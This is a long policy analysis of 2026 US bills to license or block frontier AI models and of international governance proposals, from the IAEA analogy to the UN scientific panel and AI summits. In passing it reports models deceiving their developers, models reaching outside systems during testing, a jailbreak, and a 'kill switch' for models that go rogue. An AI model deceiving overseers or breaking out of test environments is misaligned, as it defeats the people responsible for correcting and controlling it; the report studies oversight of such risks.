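Seven weeks later, on July 23, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier model provisions as a separate bill with four cosponsors. In all, three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored it. One of the Democrats, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, called the bill imperfect but said the country needed one that could "actually pass this Congress and get signed into law" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)).

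The new bill moved responsibility from CAISI to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. It also added the power that the June draft had lacked. The Commerce Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out the procedure:

1. On a preliminary finding, the Secretary could issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first.
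2. A final order would need a full written finding. It would last up to 90 days, and renewing it would take a fresh finding.
3. The developer could ask for a fast hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to federal court.
4. Breaking an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and doing so willfully would be a crime.

According to the summary, this is the only way a federal official could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Had it been law in June 2026, Howard Lutnick could not lawfully have used an export control letter against Anthropic for that reason. He would have had to find a present or impending danger of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage, which would have been difficult if Anthropic was right that the jailbreak exposed a few minor flaws. However, a provisional order could have kept Fable 5 off the market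 for 45 days, while the actual controls lasted 18. He might also have used export controls by citing a different reason, such as foreign access to the model.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) kept the threshold of 10^26 operations, although Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less. The act lets the under secretary raise the threshold but not lower it. If a developer trained a dangerous model with half that much computing, Congress would have to pass a new law before the regulator could cover it.

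Obernolte and Trahan did take some criticism of the June draft into account. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* had pointed out that, unlike the state laws, the draft did not count a model's deceiving its developer as a safety incident. The July bill counted such deception if it showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. But the sponsors dropped the whistleblower protections, as *Congress moves at tech pace* noted.

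They also narrowed the preemption to state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risks. The Foundation for American Innovation, which praised the bill, described this as overriding new state laws. According to Trahan's summary, the clause was aimed at statutes like SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's audit law, so it was probably also meant to affect existing laws.

### The bills of December

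By early December the terms had changed almost completely. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a review for the newsletter Transformer, reports that none of the three main bills preempts stronger state laws. Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte, though she says they are still talking. The revised bill would still let the government block dangerous models but contains no binding federal safety standards.

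Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organizations would do the testing. In September, Schiff had argued for "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies and for a law requiring every company to accept them (Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*).

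The third bill, the SAFE AI Act, would place federal evaluators inside the companies to test models against government standards, both before internal use and before release. Its sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah, released an outline on November 19 and a discussion draft soon afterward. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. If a model broke into a hospital's computers during a test, for example, the hospital could seek damages from the developer.

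CAISI could also make a company set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" of its models and keep people meaningfully in charge of the work. Hashim and colleagues interpret this as letting CAISI ban fully automated AI research. They considered the bill the strongest of the three and its timetable its biggest weakness. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would begin 18 months after enactment. If Trump signed the bill in March 2027, routine testing would start around September 2028.

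| | Great American AI Act (June draft) | FRONTIER Act (July, with later revisions) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | CAISI, in Commerce | New under secretary in Commerce | New regulator in Commerce | Commerce Secretary and CAISI |
| Who tests or audits | Licensed private auditors | Licensed private auditors | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside companies |
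| Power to block a model | None in the frontier provisions | Yes, for dangerous models | Yes; approval needed before release | Yes, if unacceptably dangerous |
| Liability | Civil penalties; auditors mostly immune from lawsuits | Civil penalties; criminal for willfully defying an order (July) | Not reported | Developers liable for models' unintended actions against others |
| State laws | Overrides laws on model development for three years | July: overrides rules on transparency, audits and incidents. Revised: stronger state laws survive | Stronger state laws survive | Stronger state laws survive |
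| Start | Center within 60 days; main company duties after a year | Main rules within 180 days; main company duties after a year (July) | Not reported | Emergency orders almost at once; most measures after 18 months |
| Sponsors | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) and four others | July: three Republicans, three Democrats. Revised: Trahan (D) | Schiff (D) | Jacobs (D), Beyer (D), Maloy (R) |

### Which comes closest to the 2023 designs?

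The MONITOR Act most closely follows Altman's proposal. Developers would need permission to release a model, and outsiders would test it. Under the SAFE AI Act, testing would start before a company used a model internally, which addresses a concern Anderljung and colleagues had about release licenses. The act would also let officials limit how quickly a company's models improved, which none of the main 2023 designs would have done.

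The original FRONTIER Act would have done fairly well on the five conditions for a real regulator, although it licensed only auditors. It rested on a statute, could stop a release in an emergency, required published rules and gave developers a hearing and an appeal. It was weakest on staff and money. None of the nine sections in Trahan's summary provides a budget, whereas the June draft had authorized $100 million a year. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the related complaint that the Commerce Secretary could appoint anyone as under secretary without a Senate vote, even though the under secretary would be one of the most important AI regulators in the world.

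Some members of Congress have kept more of the 2023 language. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025, two years after their licensing framework. It would bar developers from releasing a model trained with more than 10^26 operations unless they complied with an Energy Department testing program (Legisletter's *S. 2938*). A year later, Bernie Sanders proposed a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, as Marcus had. His bill would also permanently ban artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people (Barrett 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The ban makes his bill much harder to pass than a licensing law.

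### What the courts would allow

Congress can regulate products sold across state lines, and the FRONTIER Act's definitions repeat the phrase "interstate or foreign commerce" throughout, presumably to help the law survive a court challenge. The larger legal risks are in how Congress writes the law and what the regulator does with it.

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress before it decides a matter of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court applied this doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), when it rejected the EPA's attempt to use a vague part of the Clean Air Act to push power companies away from coal. Control over the release of frontier models would almost certainly count as a major question. If Congress merely told the Commerce Department to promote safe AI, and the department then began refusing licenses, a court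 would probably stop it.

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court also ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Judges now decide for themselves what the law means. This would limit an AI regulator more than most agencies, because AI changes faster than Congress can amend a statute, and officials could no longer rely on courts to defer to them when they applied old wording to new systems.

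Neither decision prevents Congress from creating a licensing agency, but both make explicit drafting more important. Congress can still expressly give an agency discretion, for example by telling it to set minimum safety requirements by rule, as the FRONTIER Act does. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors were wise to name the power to limit capability growth, since no agency could safely infer it. But a regulator has no discretion over a number written into the statute. If the law defines a frontier model by 10^26 operations and allows only increases, the regulator cannot lower that threshold by interpretation.

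The First Amendment is less predictable. Courts are very suspicious of laws that require people to get government permission before they speak. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court allowed states to license films only if officials decided quickly, went to court themselves to justify a ban, and got a prompt ruling from a judge. Developers could argue that a model's weights or its answers are speech too. In 1999 a federal appeals panel accepted a similar argument about encryption software, ruling that the government could not require an export license for a professor's source code. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules, so the courts never settled the question.

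The government has a good reply. In 2001 another appeals court agreed that computer code can be speech but upheld a ban on distributing a program that unlocked DVDs, because Congress was regulating what the program did. A license would be easier to defend on these grounds if it depended on whether a model could help build a biological weapon or break into a power plant than if it depended on the accuracy or political balance of the model's answers. In May 2025, early in a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida also declined to accept that a chatbot's output was protected speech.

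The July FRONTIER Act gave emergency orders short time limits, put the burden of proof on the government and allowed quick court review, much as *Freedman* requires for films. A secret standard with no deadline would be far more vulnerable in court. The hardest case would probably be a researcher who wanted to publish open weights, because a refusal would block a publication as well as a product.

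### Why the Commerce Department?

All the bills in the table put the regulator in the Commerce Department, while Blumenthal and Hawley wanted an independent body in 2023. *Trump v. Slaughter* may explain the difference, because Congress gains less from a commission whose members the president can probably fire. The Court had hinted at this outcome in September 2025, when it let Trump remove Commissioner Slaughter while her case continued.

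But the ruling doesn't fully explain the choice. Mitt Romney and his colleagues put their proposed AI office in Commerce in December 2024, when the precedent protecting commissioners still stood. The government's testing center was already in the department, so a bill could build on existing staff and agreements with companies. Obernolte also faced a White House that opposed any new rulemaking body, and giving rules to an existing department was easier to reconcile with that position than creating a commission. None of the sponsors mentioned the president's power to remove officials when Obernolte's group announced the July bill and Jacobs's group announced its outline.

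This choice has a drawback that became clearer in June 2026, when the Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic by private letter to cut off its customers. The July FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act would give the same official the power to stop a model. Congress could still protect developers from favoritism without creating an independent commission, either by requiring written findings and court review or by requiring Senate confirmation of the senior AI official.

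### The votes and the signature

No bill in the table had passed either chamber by early December. Obernolte and Trahan never introduced the June draft as a bill. The House referred their July bill to two committees on the day they introduced it (LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026)). The SAFE AI Act was still a draft, and its sponsors were asking for comments. The introduced bills will lapse on January 3, 2027, when this Congress ends, so Schiff will have to reintroduce the MONITOR Act a month after he first introduced it.

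In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were drafting a bill to give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws. In October, some Democrats feared that Republicans would push through a bill of their choosing after the election. A reported bill by the Senate majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar still appeared to be far from a deal, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

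The November elections gave Democrats control of both chambers from January. They will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills get a vote, removing an obstacle that kept Trahan and Schiff from advancing anything in 2026. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, is in line to replace Cruz as chair. Democrats are also less likely to accept a bill that overrides state AI laws, since they will no longer need a Republican chair's permission to bring up one that leaves those laws in place.

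Even with a Senate majority, Democrats will need Republican votes to end a filibuster, nine of them if they hold 51 seats. A budget bill would avoid the filibuster, but its provisions must mainly concern spending and taxes, so a licensing system would have trouble qualifying. Maloy, who sits in the House, is so far the only Republican formally backing any of the three December bills.

There are signs that more could follow. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said in October that he supported a "kill switch" for AI models that "go rogue", Hashim and Irwin reported. Hawley has a bill that would stop developers from releasing untested models. Three House Republicans backed the July version of the FRONTIER Act, which provided for emergency orders but also overrode state laws. Republicans who accept a federal power to block models may still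 insist on preemption. Democrats who would once have accepted preemption in exchange for a regulator now have three bills that leave state laws in place.

Any bill would then need Trump's signature, or two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto, which means 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Trump has become much more willing to restrain AI companies since the White House published its framework in March. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize what his administration already does. That may not persuade him to sign it, because he can already get companies to delay a model by asking. A statute would give him firmer power, but its hearings, deadlines and judges would limit how he could use it.

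## What would the international bodies have done?

Congress can regulate companies that do business in the United States, but a model released abroad can also harm Americans. Several of the people who wanted a national regulator in 2023 therefore wanted an international body too. Gary Marcus was among the earliest, calling for an international AI agency in an April 2023 *Economist* article with Anka Reuel, a computer scientist at Stanford. When he testified in May, he told senators that the world might eventually need a neutral research center for AI safety, modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva.

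By the end of that summer, people had proposed international bodies with very different jobs. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sorted them into four models. One body would assess the science, another would give poorer countries access to advanced AI, and a third would do safety research. The fourth, the only one that would have governed anyone, would set standards and perhaps check that countries followed them.

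### Inspection and enforcement

Sam Altman and two other OpenAI leaders made the best-known proposal six days after the Senate hearing. Their *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) dealt with superintelligence, which they described as AI far more capable than even artificial general intelligence. They wrote that superintelligence projects would probably need "something like an IAEA" eventually.

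The proposed international authority would have overseen any project above a set level of capability or computing power. It could have inspected systems, required audits, tested systems against safety standards, and restricted how widely developers could deploy them. Tracking chips and electricity use would have helped it find these projects. Companies would first have followed some of the rules voluntarily, and individual countries would then have made them compulsory. Each country would still have decided questions such as what an AI may say.

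Models below the threshold would have needed no licenses or audits. Altman and his colleagues thought the systems of 2023 were about as risky as other internet technologies, so the authority would have had nothing to inspect at first. This matches what Altman had told Mazie Hirono about licensing.

The same post suggested that the leading developers might agree to limit how much AI capability grows each year, with the new organization enforcing the limit. The idea got little attention then, but the SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Department a similar power over American companies.

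On June 12, UN Secretary-General António Guterres backed the executives' idea, as Global News' *AI watchdog agency proposal gets backing from UN chief* (2023) reported. He favored an agency "inspired by what the International Agency of Atomic Energy is today", according to Xinhua's *UN chief supports creation of AI watchdog body* (2023). Only governments could create one, so he promised a panel of advisers to prepare options. In 2024, the panel decided not to recommend an agency for the time being.

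### Scientific assessment and joint research

Scientists nominated by governments review published research for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and write a report on what is known. The panel does no research of its own and makes no rules. According to Ho and colleagues, 234 scientists from 66 countries wrote its most recent assessment, using about 14,000 papers. Government representatives then go through the summary with the scientists line by line, and any change has to agree with the underlying report. The process takes years, but a government that has approved every line can't easily dismiss the result.

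A similar panel for AI could have reported how much the latest models helped people make biological weapons, and left governments to decide what to do. In *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, Afina and Lewis (2023) preferred this kind of body to a nuclear-style inspectorate. Ho and colleagues were less sure it would work. Little published research on the risks of advanced AI existed for a panel to review, and governments might try to influence its findings. AI also changed so quickly that a smaller, less formal panel might be more useful.

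CERN was the usual template for joint research. Its member governments share the cost of particle accelerators that few of them could afford alone, and physicists from many countries use the machines. An AI center of this kind would have needed computing power, engineers and access to the companies' best models to work on making models more reliable and harder to misuse. Developers might well have refused access, because a visiting researcher could copy a model or learn how to build a rival. The center might also have hired safety researchers away from the companies where they were most needed.

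Some people use "CERN for AI" to mean something much more ambitious. An article in Lawfare describes a proposal by Ian Hogarth, who chaired Britain's AI Safety Institute, for an "Island", a highly secure laboratory where countries would study superintelligence together. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has supported a similar plan for the final few years of work on artificial general intelligence. Such a laboratory could end the race between developers only if nobody did the same research elsewhere, so it would also need inspectors.

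The body for sharing AI would have resembled Gavi, which buys vaccines for poor countries. It could have offered access to advanced models as a reward for joining an agreement on safety. But a model useful for medicine may also be useful for making weapons, and each new recipient would increase the risk of a leak.

### Certifying countries

The most detailed design came in August 2023 from Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. It would have worked roughly as follows:

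1. An International AI Organization sets minimum safety standards.
2. It checks whether each country has put the standards into law and can enforce them. It certifies countries, not companies.
3. Certified countries refuse to import goods if AI from an uncertified country went into making them. They can also stop selling advanced chips to uncertified countries.
4. In a stricter version, a country has to adopt these trade bans itself before it can be certified.

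Step 4 deals with a common weakness of international agreements. Punishing a country that breaks the rules also hurts the country that imposes the punishment, so each government would rather leave it to another. Under the stricter version, every member's law would already include the punishment, and governments would have to act to avoid imposing it.

Trager and colleagues borrowed much of this from civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each country supervises its airlines. It can't ground planes itself, but the FAA can keep a country's airlines out of the United States if that country falls short of the agency's standards. An international anti-money-laundering body uses similar pressure, and the share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. This is decent evidence that such pressure gets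 countries to change their laws, though it doesn't show that money laundering has fallen.

Import bans would be harder to enforce for AI than for planes. A country can stop a banned plane when it lands, but a customs officer can't tell whether the engineers who designed a car used a banned model. Trager and colleagues accepted that software is harder to control than physical goods and that trade controls would have to adapt.

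They also sketched the national laws that the organization might require. A country would license companies that train large models, data centers with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, and any model trained with more than 10^24 operations. That training threshold is a hundredth of the usual American one and would have covered GPT-4.

The plan assumed that the leading AI countries would soon have national regulators, with licensing or something close to it. Congress has not created one. If the organization had existed in December 2026 with these standards, it could not have certified the United States. Its members would have had to ban products made with American AI or lower the standards, and most would probably have lowered them. Congress's failure to create a regulator would therefore have badly damaged this design even if every other government had supported it.

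| Proposed body | Precedent | Main job | Could it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's authority | IAEA | Inspect and test the most capable systems | Yes |
| International AI Organization (Trager and colleagues) | Civil aviation, shipping and money-laundering bodies | Certify countries' AI rules | No, but national regulators could |
| Governance organization (Ho and colleagues) | Civil aviation body, IAEA | Set standards, perhaps monitor compliance | Not specified |
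| Scientific commission (Ho and colleagues) | Climate panel | Assess the evidence | No |
| Safety project (Ho and colleagues) | CERN | Do safety research | No |
| Access partnership (Ho and colleagues) | Gavi | Share advanced AI | No |

### How the IAEA works

People who asked for "an IAEA for AI" often wanted an agency with more power than the IAEA has. Joining the IAEA, for example, does not open a country to general inspection.

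Under its statute, the IAEA inspects projects and materials it has supplied, or others when the countries involved ask it to. The broader duty to accept inspections comes from the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which requires each member without nuclear weapons to sign a safeguards agreement with the agency. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, which the treaty recognizes as nuclear-weapon states, are not required to accept these inspections, but all five have let the agency inspect some civilian sites.

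The inspections are largely bookkeeping. A country declares how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors then count the fuel rods or containers, measure some of their contents, and compare the results with the declaration and the operator's records, as Nuclear Engineering International explains. Between visits, the agency relies on seals and cameras.

According to IAEA training slides, a "significant quantity", roughly enough that a country might be able to build a bomb, is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. If a country declares 40 containers with 2 kilograms of plutonium in each and inspectors find only 36, a significant quantity is missing. The agency aims to detect such a loss within a month if the material is ready to use in a weapon, and within a year if it would need much more processing.

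This method works best on material that a country has declared. Iraq ran a secret nuclear program in the 1980s while inspectors visited its declared sites, and the agency learned the program's size only after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency then began to use information from national intelligence services and took steps to protect their sources.

If inspectors find a violation, they report it to the agency's director general, who passes the report to its board of 35 countries. The board tells the country to fix the problem and notifies the UN Security Council. The agency can cut off its own help, ask for its materials back and suspend the country's membership rights. Sanctions or military action are up to the Security Council, where each of the five nuclear-weapon states has a veto.

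The IAEA has more than 275 inspectors and is responsible for safeguards in 190 countries. Afina and Lewis considered its record very good apart from Iraq, though they noted that it had failed to change North Korea's behavior.

The International Atomic Energy Agency cannot order a country to close a reactor, but OpenAI wanted an authority that could restrict the deployment of a model. An AI body with the same rules as the agency would also have required countries like Brazil and Japan to accept inspections of their AI projects, while largely exempting the United States and China, where most frontier models are built.

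### The Baruch Plan

Governments had considered a much stronger nuclear authority before they settled for the IAEA. In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations. Under it, an international organization would control the raw materials for bombs and be the only body allowed to carry out dangerous nuclear work. The United States would eventually give up its bombs, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator.

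The Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested its own bomb in 1949. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and several discuss the plan's failure. According to one, the Soviets saw the plan as a way to make American dominance permanent, because other countries would have had to stop their own work while the United States kept its lead. According to another, the early Cold War, secrecy, domestic politics and governments' reluctance to give up sovereignty also contributed.

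President Eisenhower proposed a more modest agency in his "Atoms for Peace" speech in December 1953. Seventy countries signed its statute in October 1956 (Bechhoefer and Stein, 1957, *Atoms for Peace*). The agency opened in 1957, eleven years after Baruch's speech, and did not control the world's uranium or hold any monopoly.

Even then, the IAEA took a long time to become the inspectorate that Altman had in mind. It dates its first field inspection to 1962 and its first comprehensive agreements under the Non-Proliferation Treaty to 1972 (IAEA, 2022). Röhrlich, a historian of the agency, writes in her short essay *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that governments chose the controls they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones. She adds that Eisenhower also wanted to make nuclear technology respectable and to secure American leadership in it.

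This history offers some support for asking early. According to one study Hatz reviewed, the shock of the bomb led leaders around 1946 to take seriously ideas that would normally have seemed naive. Chatham House (2026) judges international coordination on AI "close to impossible" at present and similarly urges governments to plan now for what they would do after an AI crisis.

### Does the nuclear comparison hold?

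Afina and Lewis made the most basic objection in June 2023. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make and leave traces that inspectors can detect. AI is mostly software. Someone can steal a model by copying its weights, which leaves the original in place, so an inspector would not find anything missing as they would after a theft of plutonium. The copy can then run on far fewer chips than the original took to train.

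They also wrote that there was no hard evidence of catastrophic risk from AI. That was reasonable in 2023 but is less persuasive now that governments hold back models because of what those models can do to computer networks.

Supporters of inspection reply that inspectors can count chips even if they cannot count software. Two developers cannot use the same chip at full capacity at once, and training a frontier model takes thousands of chips in large buildings that use a lot of electricity. Trager and colleagues suggested an international register of advanced chips, each with its own identification number. Data centers would account for every chip they bought and, much as in Microsoft's plan, report customers who trained frontier models. Regulators would also need a technical way to confirm that a developer had trained a model on the chips it declared.

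A leading chip of 2023 could do about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second during training. A data center with 1,000 of them would take about 29 days to reach 10^24 operations and nearly eight years to reach 10^26. An inspector who knew where all the large clusters were would therefore know where anyone could train a frontier model in a reasonable time. A developer might try to split the work among several smaller data centers, which is one reason to make all of them report.

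The reply is fairly strong for training new models, but it doesn't address copies of existing ones. The amount of computing power that matters also keeps changing, as with any compute threshold. Eight kilograms of plutonium is as dangerous now as it was in 1972, but a significant quantity of computing power "will always be a moving target", as PRCP (2024), a policy brief from the Peace Research Center Prague, pointed out. Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the computing cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train would cost $1 million four years later, and many more organizations could afford it. An inspectorate that counted chips would have to watch more and more data centers or accept missing some dangerous models.

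Speed is a problem for the institutions too. The IAEA took fifteen years from its founding to reach its first comprehensive agreements under the treaty, while AI developers release new models every few months. Afina and Lewis suggested learning from the International Telecommunication Union, which updates its rules on radio frequencies at regular conferences, but these are three or four years apart. Ho and colleagues thought urgent risks might need a smaller group of countries to act first, even though this would make the others less willing to join.

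Critics also point out that governments controlled most of the risky nuclear technology in the 1950s, while companies build most frontier models. American companies invested about $47 billion in AI in 2022 and the federal government about $3 billion, according to figures that Trager and colleagues cite. But private companies also run many of the nuclear plants that the IAEA inspects, and nearly all airlines are businesses. In each case, the international body deals with governments, which regulate the companies, so private control of AI matters less than it first appears.

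Protecting secrets is a harder problem. The IAEA's statute forbids its staff to reveal industrial secrets, but some countries are thought to have used the agency to learn about nuclear technology. An AI inspector who saw how a company trained its best model could leave with knowledge worth billions of dollars, and a rival government might want it for military reasons. For this reason, Trager and colleagues would have kept international inspectors out of the leading companies and left inspections to national regulators.

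## What became of the proposals at the United Nations and the AI summits?

None of the designs for an international inspectorate reached negotiations. By December 2026 governments had set up a UN scientific panel, a UN conference on AI, a network of testing institutes and a series of summits, but none could inspect a developer or hold back a model. The United States helped start several of them under President Biden, then voted against some and stayed out of others under President Trump. But the UN's advisers had already decided against an agency in 2024, while Biden was still in office.

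### The advisory body

In October 2023, Guterres appointed the advisers he had promised, the High-level Advisory Body on AI. Its 39 members came from governments, companies, universities and advocacy groups, and served in a personal capacity. They included Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. Under its instructions, the body could recommend the functions, form and timeline of a new international agency.

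The UN AI Advisory Body's interim report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2023), dealt mainly with the functions that international governance should perform and left the choice of institution for later.

*Governing AI for Humanity*, the final report of the UN's AI advisory body, made seven recommendations in September 2024: a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a network to train officials and researchers, a global fund, common rules on training data and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. It did "not currently recommend" an international AI agency.

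Their two main reasons were that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers of "reporting, monitoring, verification and enforcement", and that governments had shown little interest in an expensive new organization. They had also limited themselves to what the UN could realistically do within a year, and they doubted the nuclear comparison for much the same reasons as its earlier critics.

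The members also described what might change their minds: the prospect of AI systems that nobody could control or contain, the use of systems that nobody could trace to a person, company or government, or signs of superintelligence. They admitted that if governments waited for a threat to appear, any response might come too late, so they wanted scientists to keep watch in the meantime.

The first trigger looked much closer by the autumn of 2026, after three American developers disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during testing. No government is known to have asked the UN to reconsider an agency for that reason.

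### The votes at the General Assembly

The Biden administration's main initiative at the UN was a resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, which the General Assembly adopted without a vote in March 2024. Linda Thomas-Greenfield, the American ambassador, said UN members had "chosen to govern artificial intelligence rather than let it govern us". The resolution encouraged countries to adopt safeguards and share the benefits of AI, but it did not bind them or create an institution.

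On September 22, 2024, days after the advisers' final report, the Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact as part of a wider agreement, the Pact for the Future. The ITU's *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence* reproduces the AI section, in which governments promised to establish a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance but asked only for options on funding.

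The United States joined the consensus. The main objection came from Russia, which wanted to add a clause against UN interference in countries' domestic affairs. The Assembly voted 143 to 7, with 15 abstentions, not to consider it.

Working out the details took another eleven months. The UN General Assembly's resolution *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) set the panel's size at 40 experts and required their reports to be "non-prescriptive", meaning they should not recommend policies. The Assembly adopted it without a vote on August 26, although Trump was now president. His diplomats could have forced a vote. According to the UN, they did so at the same meeting on a routine text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, and cast the only vote against it.

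The United States then hardened its position. On September 24, 2025, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". The UN launched the Dialogue the next day, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*.

In February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on appointing the panel's 40 members. Its representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the expert whom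 Russia had nominated. Newsday reported that American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favor, along with Russia and China.

Another 72 of the 193 member states cast no vote, so the count is stronger evidence of the United States' isolation than of how much other countries cared. The vote did not keep Americans off the panel. Martha Palmer, one of the 40 experts, is from the United States, though members don't represent their governments.

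### The panel and the Dialogue in 2026

The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence released its *Preliminary Report* (2026) on July 1, less than five months after its members were appointed. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the report's findings. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15%. The length of the software tasks that AI agents could complete was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling the agents lagged behind.

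The panel's co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, made no policy recommendations because they thought recommending policies would politicize the evidence. The first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the UN (2026).

This is roughly the climate-panel model from 2023, but without the slow line-by-line approval that makes a report hard for governments to dismiss.

The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on July 6 and 7. Delegations from 163 countries attended, including more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The United States sent a senior adviser from the White House science office. She spoke about a "transformative new industry" and the benefits of wide adoption, according to notes published by the G20 Interfaith Forum (2026).

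The Dialogue is a forum for discussion. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* explains that the Dialogue produces summaries written by its co-chairs, who in 2026 came from El Salvador and Estonia. Governments do not have to sign or follow these summaries. The Assembly has so far provided for one more session, in New York in May 2027.

Tanner and colleagues report that, in the 1,500 written submissions sent before the Geneva meeting, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with computing power, skills and institutions) first. Most other groups ranked safety first. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes the meeting largely in terms of the technological gap that separates the United States and China from everyone else. A government with no frontier developers and little computing power may reasonably worry more about being left out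 than about inspecting other countries' laboratories.

### Guterres's one-year deadline

Guterres became more insistent in the autumn, warning on September 16 that isolated voluntary pauses, which nobody could verify, would not solve the problem, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Five days later, leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human supervision of the most advanced systems, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*.

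On November 23, at the end of an AI safety summit in Barbados, Guterres asked member states to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. The framework would include "independent, credible oversight", according to the paraphrase in Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Countries could begin by agreeing on safety measures, testing and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

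He told the Security Council the next day that this meant "common baselines for frontier AI systems" and common methods for evaluating and verifying risks. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported that he also wanted AI companies held to the same standard as aviation, medicine and nuclear energy. His request goes well beyond what the Dialogue can do and is closer to the agency he had favored in June 2023. But he did not specify who would verify the risks or what would happen to a developer that failed.

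As of December 5, no government is known to have offered a draft or proposed a date for talks. Twelve days is too short to judge the call, but the timing is awkward. Guterres leaves office on December 31, so the deadline will come under his successor. The obvious meeting for talks is the May session in New York, but it has no mandate to negotiate, and only the member states can start a formal process.

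Participants at the Barbados summit also had divided aims. They supported an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, but the text they issued, the Bridgetown Call to Action, urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in poorer countries.

### The summits, from Bletchley to New Delhi

The AI summits moved faster than the UN because a host could invite whom it liked and ask only for signatures.

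Britain held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a non-binding declaration that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They resolved to identify the risks together and to develop their own policies, which could differ by country. A smaller group, which included the United States but not China, also agreed, without binding commitments, that governments should help test models before and after release.

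The most lasting result of the Bletchley summit is a scientific report, which Bengio also leads. More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), and 29 countries named representatives to its advisory panel. The United States backed the 2025 edition but declined to back this one.

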